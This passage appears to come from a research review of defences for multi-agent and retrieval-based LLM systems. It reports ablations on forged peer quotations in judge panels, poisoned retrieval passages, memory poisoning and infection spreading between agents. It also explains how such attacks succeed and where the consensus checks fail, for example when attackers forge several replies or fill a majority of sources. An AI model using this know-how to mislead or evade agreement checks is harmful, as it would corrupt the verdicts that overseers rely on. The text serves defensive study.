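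Jin and colleagues also estimated the penalty for these decisions, counting a wrong action as 10 and a withheld action as 1. Withholding every action gives a penalty of 1 per decision. PACT's rule gave 0.87, which is only slightly better. Requiring two separate origins instead of three raised the penalty to 1.64. The 10-to-1 ratio is only illustrative, but it is useful to compare any agreement check with withholding every action.

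The test closest to ordinary use had no attacker. Two Qwen3-VL models judged recordings of robots from five cameras, with four prompts per camera and 720 decisions per model. To release an action, the system also required the right target and a change in the evidence over time. The table shows how many correct actions it released out of 60.

| Counting rule | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
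| Grouped by camera | 47 | 43 |
| Every output counted separately | 48 | 42 |
| One output per camera | 45 | 44 |

With the requirements on target and timing in place, none of the three rules released a wrong action. Without them, each rule released 86 wrong actions with the larger model and 91 with the smaller one. The requirements provided the protection in this test, and counting by origin added no detectable protection.

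### Panel-consensus verification

Panel-consensus verification compares a message attributed to another agent with what the other agents said independently. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested it on seven models from different companies. Each model judged which of two answers about an image was better. Before seeing the answers, it replied to a question about the detail on which they differed. The system could then quote that reply to another model before the other model gave its final verdict.

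The attacker replaces this quotation with a plausible false statement. These forgeries overturned 35.4% of correct verdicts, while genuine mistakes by other models overturned 23.6%. The forgeries were more concise and confident, so the difference may come from how they were written. Labelling a model's own statement as a peer's had almost no effect, so the models were not simply deferring to their peers.

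The defence checks the quotation against the majority of the other models' independent replies. If they disagree, it discards the quotation and uses the verdict that the model gave without it. On the larger of two test sets, with 1,100 questions, the results were:

| Measure | Check off | Check on |
|---|---|---|
| Forged false statements blocked | 0% | 84.9% |
| Genuine correct statements rejected | 0% | 4.9% |
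| Forged but correct statements rejected | 0% | 15.1% |
| Accuracy lost to forged false statements | 20.3 points | 0.5 points |

The majority in these figures excludes the reply of the model that receives the quotation. Counting that reply raised the share of blocked forgeries only slightly, to 87.0%.

If all the forgeries were equally harmful, letting through 15.1% of them would have lowered accuracy by about 3 points. The actual drop was much smaller, probably because a forgery passes when most of the other models have made the same mistake. The model receiving it is then more likely to be wrong already, so there are fewer correct verdicts to overturn.

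This is a fairly clean ablation because the models and forged statements are the same whether the check is on or off. But a system that ignored every quotation would lose no accuracy to forgeries, so the check is useful only if genuine quotations help. With the check on, genuine quotations raised accuracy by an estimated 1.9 points. An earlier version of this calculation gave 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.0. The data therefore do not establish that the check is better than ignoring quotations.

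Shu did not test an attacker who forges several replies at once, and acknowledges that such an attacker or a blind spot shared by the whole panel could defeat the check. A shared blind spot is a real concern because in 61.5% of the errors Shu classified, the model also gave the wrong verdict without seeing the image. Models that rely on similar assumptions instead of the image could agree on the same false statement. A more persuasive set of forgeries did 1.28 times as much damage, but Shu tuned them to mislead a model rather than to pass the check.

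### Other reported ablations

Few published ablations isolate the effect of agreement between separate agents. Shu's does so most clearly, while PACT's check concerns sources of evidence rather than agents. Several other studies remove a similar check, but they also change things other than the agreement score or measure a different kind of consistency.

KeywordAgg, one of the defences Dahal and Xiong tested, is based on a method that answers from each retrieved passage separately and keeps the keywords that recur. Switching it off removes both the separate answers and the counting, so the effect of counting alone is unknown. With one poisoned passage, KeywordAgg reduced the share of responses that endorsed the attacker's answer from 42% to 20% on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, it removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it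 in 15 others.

*AegisAgent* (2025) protects systems that identify a person's activity from sensor data. Its consistency check compares the sensor data with the text prompt, not one agent with another. Removing this check lowered detection accuracy to 46–49%, but removing the component that does the final reasoning lowered it much further, to 7–8%. Accuracy was 53–57% without the input filter.

In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), each agent simulates several personas and looks for signs of infection in their responses. The F1 for detecting infected agents was 26.8% when all the personas were identical and more than 85.8% when they differed. This supports using varied second opinions, but the personas belong to one agent and so share whatever has compromised it.

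*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) has agents score one another and traces those scores back through the network to find the attacker. Its ablation removes the tracing but keeps the scores, so it does not measure what the scores contribute.

For ordinary errors, Hamidieh and colleagues found that adding disagreement between models to a model's own inconsistency improved the ranking of wrong answers and the choice of when to abstain. But removing the disagreement term also replaced samples from five models with samples from one, so the comparison changes both the score and the agents.

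*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) estimates the most that a second model could improve detection. It trains one detector on how a model's answers relate to each other, and a second detector that also uses how those answers relate to another model's. If the second detector is hardly better, no formula for the agreement score is likely to help much. A designer could run this test before choosing a formula.

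| Study | Component | Threat | Models and sample | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Corroboration check | False agreement between three sources | Constructed evidence; 31,200 decisions | No wrong actions admitted | 7.7% of decisions were wrong actions |
| Shu | Comparison with the panel | One forged quotation | Seven vision-language models; 1,100 questions | 0.5 points of accuracy lost | 20.3 points lost |
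| *SMSR* | Matching by verdict instead of exact text | Poisoned memory | 15 scenarios, five responses each | 13.3% attack success (37.8% over 450 runs) | 93.3% attack success |
| Dahal and Xiong | All of KeywordAgg | One poisoned passage | Llama-3-8B; 100 Natural Questions queries | 20% endorsed the attacker's answer | 42% endorsed it |
| Luo and colleagues | Excluding suspects from the vote | Two cooperating attackers among five agents | Three models; three sets of 400 questions | 69.6% right | 62.7% right |
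| *AegisAgent* | Consistency between sensor data and text | Injected instructions | Five target models; 15 attack types | Higher detection accuracy for every attack type | 46–49% detection accuracy |
| *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* | Different personas within each agent | An attack that spreads between agents | 800 agents | F1 above 85.8% | F1 of 26.8% |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Disagreement between models | Ordinary errors | Five models with 7–9 billion parameters; ten tasks | Better ranking of wrong answers | Worse ranking |

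In several attack tests, the attacker controlled only a small part of what the system compared, such as one quotation or one passage. Dahal and Xiong also tested KeywordAgg with five poisoned passages, enough to fill all five places in the retrieved set. Among questions where the judge gave a clear verdict, the share of responses endorsing the attacker's answer rose from 38% with one poisoned passage to 71% with five on HotpotQA, and from 23% to 57% on Natural Questions. An ablation with a single poisoned source would not have shown this loss of protection, so the designer should repeat the ablation with enough poisoned sources to form a majority.
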